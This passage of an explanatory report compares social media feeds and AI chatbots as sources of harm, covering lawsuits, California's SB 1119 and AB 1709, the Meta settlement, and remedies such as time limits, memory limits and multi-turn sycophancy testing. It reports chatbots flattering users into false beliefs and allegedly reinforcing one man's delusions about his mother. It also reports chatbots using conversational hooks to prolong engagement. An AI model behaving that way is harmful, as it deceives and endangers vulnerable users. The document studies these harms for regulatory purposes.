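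The legal test was whether each company's negligence had been a "substantial factor" in harming her. California's standard jury instruction describes this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. American University's *What does the Meta and YouTube ruling mean for the future* (2026) argues that this rule neutralises the defence that teenagers' mental health is complicated, but it does so only partly. A judge can add to the standard instruction that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so a complicated history still matters when it could explain the whole illness.

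The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days and found against both companies on 25 March 2026. Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies. The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation. It also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. These percentages divide responsibility between the two defendants and do not mean that the platforms caused all of Kaley's depression. Unlike the excess fraction, they are not probabilities.

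On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to set aside the verdict or order a new trial. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, she found substantial evidence that design features had caused Kaley's harms "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from a firm that represents Kaley, quotes a further finding that Meta never adequately warned young users about these features. The order confirms that the jury had enough evidence to reach its verdict, but it isn't an independent finding about what made Kaley ill.

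Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube filed one less than a week later (AP, 2026). The companies' detailed arguments come in later filings. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, wrote on his blog that the industry could face existential liability if it loses. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* reports his list of possible grounds for an appeal. One is that Kaley's lawyers did not cleanly prove causation in someone with earlier trauma. Others are that product liability law was built for physical products and physical injuries, and that Section 230 and the First Amendment bar the claims.

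A second trial, over the claims of two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., might have shown whether the result depended on Kaley's particular history. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that the two sides argued beforehand over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Such evidence could reveal another cause of their distress, or lead jurors to blame a parent for harm that an app had made worse. Meta settled with K.D.B. after jury selection began in October, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Snap then settled too, according to UA.News' *Snap settles lawsuit over alleged harm to teenagers’ mental health*, so the case produced no verdict.

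### Suing over harm to many people

A state can sometimes sue without having to trace harm to one person. The day before the verdict in Kaley's case, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken state law and harmed children's mental health and safety. The jury set civil penalties of $375 million, and Meta said it would appeal. Because the state brought the case, its claim did not depend on a single child's medical history. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta in a separate case about data privacy and hate speech.

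School districts have made a similar argument, saying that they pay for the effects of social media on whole groups of pupils. In November 2026, a California appeals court refused to revive claims from four districts in different states, agreeing with a lower court that they could not sue for negligence and nuisance, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

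### Other people's posts and the company's own text

Section 230 limits the evidence of harm a plaintiff can use, because a platform generally isn't liable as the publisher of what its users write. The posts that Molly Russell saved were central to the inquest, but the jurors in Los Angeles had to ignore content of that kind. A family in California could have a record of every disturbing post a feed displayed and still be unable to base its claim on what the posts said.

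Kaley's lawyers avoided this by suing over design. According to The Fashion Law's *Design on Trial*, Judge Kuhl had distinguished in November 2025 between features connected with publishing, which Section 230 might protect, and notification timing, engagement loops and the lack of parental controls, which it might not. Critics consider the distinction artificial. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) argues that nobody would become addicted to Instagram if it kept the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations but showed only paint drying.

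The example shows that design can't cause the harm without content, but both can be necessary for an injury. If Instagram had offered Kaley the same videos ten at a time and then stopped, she might have put her phone down. The criticism is more convincing when the harm comes from a particular kind of post. It is hard to judge whether a feed of posts about self-harm injured a girl without considering what the posts were about.

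The verdict also reveals little about ranking by predicted engagement. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* lists recommendation systems among the features the plaintiff blamed, along with infinite scroll and autoplay. The jury gave one answer about the "design or operation" of each platform, so its verdict doesn't identify which feature mattered most. Infinite scroll doesn't depend on ranking, since a chronological feed can also be endless. Ranking may also be the hardest feature to separate from content on appeal, because choosing and ordering other people's posts is closer to a publisher's work than sending a notification at midnight.

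Section 230 applies less clearly to chatbots because their replies don't come from another user. If a stranger's video tells the office worker that kind colleagues are often hiding something, the platform can say that the stranger is responsible. When a chatbot tells him that Dana covered his shift to keep up appearances, the company's own model wrote the sentence. The company could reply that the model's text derives from what other people wrote in its training data. But according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, that defense is hard to sustain when the model writes something new in response to a prompt. The commentary also notes that Section 230 has not been central to the individual lawsuits against AI companies so far, and that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in 2023, during oral argument in a case about Google, that the law might not cover generated text.

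The boundary would be less clear for a chatbot that mainly quoted other people's posts or for a feed that added its own summary to each one.

AI companies rely more on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or punish speech, including by awarding damages in a lawsuit. In Kaley's case, Meta cited *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court recognised in 2024 that the amendment protects platforms' editorial judgments about other people's posts. Judge Kuhl replied that the Court had not addressed harm from a platform's design in that case.

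Character Technologies raised the same defence against Megan Garcia. It compared conversations with its chatbots to those with video game characters, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss most of the suit. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage". She did allow the company to assert its users' right to receive that output, according to an AP report on Middle Tennessee State University's website. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, says Conway relied on an opinion in *Moody* in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether the First Amendment protects what an algorithm produces without human intervention.

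Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that Judge Conway allowed claims for wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, and product liability over the app's design to proceed, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. When a defendant asks for dismissal, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

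Free speech groups and scholars criticised the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the ruling's First Amendment analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that words that answer a person's questions are plainly speech. The criticism has some force, because a model's replies can inform or persuade people much as a book does, regardless of who or what wrote them. In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The case then settled, so no higher court reviewed her ruling, and other judges don't have to follow it.

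OpenAI has since made related arguments over the shooting at Florida State University. In *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, Field (2026) reported that the company told a federal court in October 2026 that chatbots aren't liable for criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product. A widow replied that the First Amendment can't shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A ruling on these points would give other courts more guidance than the Garcia case does on answers that contain accurate information.

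These defences complicate lawsuits over chatbots. A chatbot's replies are often the plaintiffs' best evidence of how it influenced someone, and unlike the content of a feed, they probably fall outside Section 230. But the more a claim depends on the wording of those replies, the more it resembles a claim about speech. Families therefore have a reason to sue over memory, sycophancy and missing safeguards, much as Kaley's lawyers sued over infinite scroll, even when they have a disturbing transcript.

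### Whether better records would close the gap

The difference in how easily harm can be traced to chatbots and to feeds depends largely on what records companies keep and who can obtain them. If a chatbot company deleted every conversation after a day, while a platform gave users a full log of what their feeds had shown them and why, feed harm would often be easier to trace than chatbot harm, even though neither product would be doing anything different to its users. American law adds to the current difference by limiting how plaintiffs can use records of other people's posts.

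Even if platforms logged everything, chat records would show more of a user's reasoning than feed logs would. People tell a chatbot what they believe and why, so its records can show an idea passing from a reply into a user's plans. A feed's log would show what a user saw and how long they looked at it, but little of what they thought. This difference supports the view that conversation causes harm through a distinct mechanism when a user acts on something the chatbot suggested.

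Chat logs help much less with gradual harms. A man who loses an hour's sleep every night to a chatbot leaves the same kind of record as one who loses it to TikTok, a set of late timestamps. If months of agreeable replies make someone slightly less satisfied with his friends, as in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, no single message will reveal it. But a feed that repeatedly shows a depressed teenager posts about self-harm can leave evidence specific enough for a coroner to reach a conclusion about her death.

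## Whether the same remedies work for both

Lawmakers, unlike courts ruling on a past injury, have to decide what would prevent future ones. If feeds and chatbots cause the same type of harm, a measure that works on one should usually work on the other. Most of the rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, so the comparison depends largely on what each rule would change in the product.

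A remedy can also work on both products simply because it keeps people away from them. A locked cupboard protects a toddler from both bleach and knives, though they injure in different ways. The success of such a remedy would therefore be weak evidence about how either product does harm. Measures that change what happens while people use a product are more informative.

### Rules and settlements

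California now has detailed rules for both products. Its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. On 10 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, along with a social media law, AB 1709. SB 1119 replaces SB 243's rules for minors, including the break reminder every three hours, with a much longer list (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). AB 1709 bars platforms from offering autoplay or personalised feeds to users under 16 (National Law Review, *NO MORE ENDLESS SCROLLING*). OpenAI publicly supported SB 1119, while tech industry groups opposed AB 1709 (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026).

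On 26 August 2026, eight days into a federal trial, Meta agreed to a settlement that requires it to pay up to $17.1 billion and change Instagram and Facebook for users under 18. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal with 29 states that day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, notes that some observers doubt the concessions would have survived constitutional scrutiny if a law or court order had imposed them. AB 1709 imposes related restrictions by law, so it may face that objection.

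| Measure | Product | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Chatbots | In force since November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Chatbots | In force since 1 January 2026, but SB 1119 repeals its rules for minors |
| California SB 1119 | Chatbots | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July 2027 |
| California AB 1709 | Feeds | Signed on 10 September 2026 |
| Meta settlement | Feeds | Judge's approval on 26 August 2026 |
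| European Commission case against TikTok | Feeds | Preliminary findings in February 2026 |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Chatbots | Available by September 2026 |

ChatGPT for Teens is the version of OpenAI's chatbot for users under 18. OpenAI places people in it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. Users can't turn its protections off, according to the company's statement in Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*.

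### Limits on age and time

Age checks can be applied to both chatbots and feeds with almost no change. Under SB 1119, a chatbot operator must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. AB 1709 requires platforms to verify a user's age before offering an addictive feature. Another California law will require a phone's operating system to send apps the user's age bracket, using the same signal whether the app contains a feed or a chatbot.

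However, age checks wouldn't have protected Stein-Erik Soelberg, who was 56. They can also keep children from useful help, such as with homework. Both California laws avoid a complete ban by letting children use a restricted version of the product. California has gone further with toys. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes a four-year ban on making or selling toys for children under 16 that contain chatbots.

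The time limits are also similar as written. Meta must limit under-18s to two hours a day by default and block them between midnight and 6 a.m., according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). SB 1119 sets a default limit for children of one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. In both cases, only a parent can lift the limit.

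These limits should work against lost sleep on either product, because they remove the same cause. They may work less well against false beliefs on a chatbot. Someone who sends six or seven messages every ten minutes can have about 40 exchanges in the permitted hour. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, twelve sycophantic replies were enough to make an undecided user 99% confident of something false. Real people may change their minds more slowly, but a limit short enough to protect sleep can still leave plenty of time for a chatbot to reinforce a mistake.

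A night block also has a different drawback in a conversation than in a feed. At about 2:10 a.m., Mathias Habib allegedly asked ChatGPT about ending his life. A block would have prevented a harmful reply, but also a good one, and nobody would have had his message as a warning.

A monthly time limit might reduce total use without interrupting the kind of intense episode that many of the chatbot lawsuits describe. A New Mexico judge ordered Meta to limit minors to 90 hours a month, according to the news site Stocktonia. That averages three hours a day, but a teenager could use all 90 hours in one week at about 13 hours a day.

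People can also switch products. The Meta settlement accounts for this among social media companies. Its daily limit falls to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms, and roughly 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube making matching changes and payments, according to the privacy group EPIC. But a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram could still open a chatbot and start a separate two-hour allowance. This would look like a success in a trial that measured only Instagram use.

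### Reminders, labels and engagement targets

Break reminders do little if people have to switch them on. Instagram's "Take a Break" feature encourages people to stop after a set time. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, acknowledged in court that only a small percentage of teenagers used it before it became a default in 2024, according to Insights' *Meta Faces Sweeping Changes to Instagram and Facebook*. His answer didn't address whether the feature helped them. The European Commission doubted that reminders were enough even when they appeared, and its preliminary findings on TikTok criticised the app's screen-time tools as too easy to dismiss.

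The same reminder could be less effective in a conversation. On a feed, it can appear between two videos, when the user has no particular reason to watch the next, but in a chat it may interrupt an unfinished subject. The chatbot's next reply could also undo the reminder's effect, for instance with a hint like those that kept people talking for an extra 80 seconds in De Freitas and colleagues' goodbye experiment. A reminder in a chat therefore also needs a rule about what the chatbot writes afterwards.

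Labels and warnings correct different misunderstandings about feeds and chatbots. New York requires mental health warnings on platforms that use infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithmic ranking, as Geo News' *Meta adjusting teen-focused policies to draw young users back to Instagram* (2025) reports. California's SB 243 requires a notice that a chatbot isn't human, but only where a reasonable person might otherwise be misled, according to a state legislative analysis of the bill. New York's law on AI companions requires such a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours.

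A notice of this kind might help someone like Soelberg, whom ChatGPT allegedly told that his love had given it a soul. It would help the office worker less. He can know that he is talking to a program and still accept its explanation of Dana's favour, perhaps because he thinks a program has no reason to flatter him. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and labels made people better at spotting sponsored books but did not clearly reduce how often people chose them.

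A ban on engagement targets would affect the products more unevenly. A feed ranked by predicted engagement would need a new way to order its posts, such as users' answers to surveys, and most people would probably notice the same day. A companion app like Chai's would lose the model that picks replies likely to keep people talking. A general assistant might change much less, because its preference training rewards replies that people like, whether or not they stay. The ban would still affect assistants if it stopped companies from choosing between versions by how many users return. That comparison probably helped the sycophantic HH version of GPT-4o reach the public.

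### Changing what a feed shows

The Meta settlement lets users under 18 choose a chronological feed and turn off autoplay. EPIC notes that parents can require either setting. AB 1709 goes further for users under 16 by removing autoplay and personalised feeds.

A chatbot has no queue of posts to put in chronological order, but this alone doesn't make its harms different from those of a feed. The two can be compared by matching each feature of a feed with whatever part of a chatbot does the same job. Autoplay, for example, supplies the next video before the user asks for it, and a chatbot can do something similar by ending an answer with a teaser or by sending the first message. SB 1119 disables push notifications for children by default, which removes one of the ways a chatbot can draw a child back.

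The reward that a chatbot company uses in training is also roughly equivalent to a feed's ranking weights. A platform can halve the weight its formula gives to replies and compare the feeds before and after. A chatbot company can change the reward too, but it then has to retrain the model and test how its answers have changed, because no published list connects the reward to a particular sentence. The remedy therefore applies to chatbots as well, but it is harder to carry out and harder for outsiders to check.

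Another option is to give users more control, though they seldom use it. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asks people about their preferences while they scroll. If someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, the extension may offer to show fewer. It then imitates the viewing behaviour of a person with those preferences so that YouTube's recommendations adjust, and it also adds and removes videos itself.

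In a ten-day study of fifteen people, some used Compass and the rest used a version in which they had to state their preferences and start the adjustment themselves. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. About 49% of the videos in their feeds were ones they wanted to see, compared with 20% in the other group, and these videos took up 59% of their viewing time, compared with 21%. The study was very small, did not measure sleep or mood, and did not separate the effect of the questions from that of the automatic adjustment. Still, the results fit Mosseri's evidence about "Take a Break" and suggest that Meta's optional chronological feed will change little unless parents require it.

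The same approach may fail on sycophancy because it depends on a gap between what people watch on impulse and what they want when they stop to think. A man who has watched an hour of gaming clips may readily agree that he would rather have watched something else. But the office worker may still want agreement after he stops to think, since he believes he is right. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three chatbots, more than half preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. A chatbot that asked the office worker how he would like it to respond could record his bias as a preference.

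### Changing what a chatbot says

SB 1119 requires operators that admit children to take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from flattering more than the context warrants or encouraging emotional dependence. This is the measure most directly aimed at agreement. It has some support from Ibrahim and colleagues, who found a small difference in social satisfaction between users of neutral and sycophantic chatbots. However, their trial involved adults and did not test whether less flattery prevents severe delusions.

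A chatbot can respond to the reason a person gives for rejecting another view, but a feed has no close equivalent. A platform could recommend fewer videos that tell people their colleagues are hostile, but each video would still be the same for everyone who watched it. Adding a video with the opposite view wouldn't necessarily help either. Li and colleagues cite research in which exposure to opposing views on social media could increase political polarisation, and they warn that a chatbot shouldn't become confrontational whenever a conversation is repetitive.

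Limiting memory is easier to specify. SB 1119 turns off a chatbot's memory between conversations for children by default, with some exceptions for those aged 16 or over. This would stop a saved note about hostile colleagues from influencing advice given a month later. It wouldn't remove earlier messages from the current conversation, and the child would still remember what the chatbot had said. The chatbots in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial kept no memory between sessions, yet the sycophantic one still had an effect. Removing a feed's memory of its users would also remove most of its personalisation, whereas a chatbot without memory can still adapt fully within a single chat.

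SB 243 and New York's law require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. SB 1119 adds a stronger duty for children. An operator that concludes a child is at credible and immediate risk must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or offer the child a direct route to a crisis line, as Eichen and Leong explain. A platform that runs a feed can do part of this. It could have detected that Molly Russell was saving post after post about self-harm, stopped recommending them and shown her a helpline. But a chatbot is already talking with the user, so its operator must also decide whether it should continue, change the subject or stop. Ending the chat prevents another bad reply, but it may leave someone alone at a dangerous moment.

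Adults usually have no linked parent, though a product could let them name a friend or relative to alert. For people with delusions, the system would have to check whether that contact had become part of the delusion. Soelberg lived with his mother, and the lawsuits allege that ChatGPT encouraged his belief that she was spying on him. An alert might have helped her get to safety, or he might have taken it as confirmation that she was watching his conversations.

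### Testing a trajectory

Most of these measures depend on someone recognising a bad reply, but the most damaging replies may look harmless on their own. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, one sycophantic reply moves an undecided user from 50% to 60% confidence. A reviewer might reasonably approve every reply in a sequence that takes the user to 99%. Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that build up this way. Their objection also applies to tests that run a conversation for many turns but grade only the final answer.

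A test could detect this by keeping the evidence fixed. Suppose a simulated office worker describes the same two incidents five times in different words. Reviewers score each reply from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports his theory, and a reply fails if it scores 8 or higher. The scores are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. No reply fails, but support has risen by four points even though the worker has given no new evidence. If the chatbot's support depended only on the evidence, the scores would have stayed near 3.

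Testers could then change one thing at a time. Li and colleagues suggest varying the order of what a user discloses, adding disagreement or a pause between sessions, changing the topic, and switching memory on or off. For example, the chatbot should reach much the same view whether the man mentions Dana's favour at the start or at the end. If he later asks about his marriage, the test would show whether the chatbot brings his suspicions about his colleagues into its advice. Williams and colleagues trained a model that treated only 2% of its users badly, so the simulated users also need to differ from one another.

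The test has to use the product as people receive it, including the company's instructions and memory settings, because these can change the replies even if the model is the same. It would still measure only the chatbot's behaviour. If a simulated user becomes isolated, that doesn't show that a person would, so claims about harm also need trials with people, such as those that lasted three or four weeks.

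Trajectory tests would work for feeds as well. Researchers could create an account that lingers on videos about family estrangement and record what share of its feed those videos make up each day for a month. The selection could narrow steadily even if every video complied with the platform's rules. Testers would record which posts appeared in a feed and how often, but for a chatbot they would also have to judge whether its reasoning had changed without good cause.

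SB 1119 requires independent audits, as well as a risk assessment before an operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot to children. Lawmakers had replaced outside audits with self-reporting in SB 243. Meta's settlement also provides for an independent auditor. These audits could detect gradual change, but only if they covered long conversations or weeks of recommendations. A company could pass a narrower audit by showing that each reply or post was acceptable on its own.

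### The privacy cost of monitoring

Detecting a harmful pattern in a real person's conversations requires examining private messages, which tests with simulated users avoid. The longer the pattern takes to develop, the more of the history the software has to examine. Feed companies collect detailed records of what people watch, which can also be revealing, but chatbot users write about their marriages, illnesses and fears in their own words. Software that tracks a user's growing despair over two months needs something close to a psychological profile, which others could misuse or steal.

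False alarms add to the cost. Suppose that 1,500 of a million teenagers show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the same share as OpenAI estimated for all ChatGPT users. Software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

correct alerts: 0.90 × 1,500 = 1,350

false alerts: 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985

About seven in every eight alerts would be mistaken. That might do little harm if an alert only displayed a helpline number. But if every alert went to a parent, nearly 10,000 families could have a frightening conversation because of a history essay or a song lyric. Some teenagers would also learn not to mention suicide to the chatbot, including those who had told nobody else. SB 1119 limits this problem by reserving its strongest response for credible and imminent threats and by letting the operator offer a crisis line instead of telling a parent.

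Deleting conversations protects privacy but makes other protections harder to provide. A California State Assembly analysis of companion chatbot legislation describes an "ephemeral mode", in which the operator permanently deletes a conversation within 48 hours. That would keep what a teenager confided out of a future data breach. It would also prevent software from detecting a change in the user over several weeks, and it could destroy the transcript a family would need to show what a chatbot had told their child.

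Age checks reduce privacy for adults as well as children. The operating system's signal may not be available when someone uses a chatbot through a web browser. Under California's proposed rules, operators could then use an age estimate from a face scan, a government identity document, or a cryptographic method that confirms whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. The cryptographic method is the least intrusive, but operators may find a face scan easier to introduce.

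Li and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, keeping it for a limited time and giving users control over what the system remembers. The amount of monitoring should also depend on the harm. An explicit threat in the current conversation may justify an immediate check, which doesn't require months of history. The case for monitoring is much weaker when the harm is a slight loss of satisfaction with one's friends. Training a chatbot to flatter people less could reduce that harm for all its users without anyone reading their conversations.
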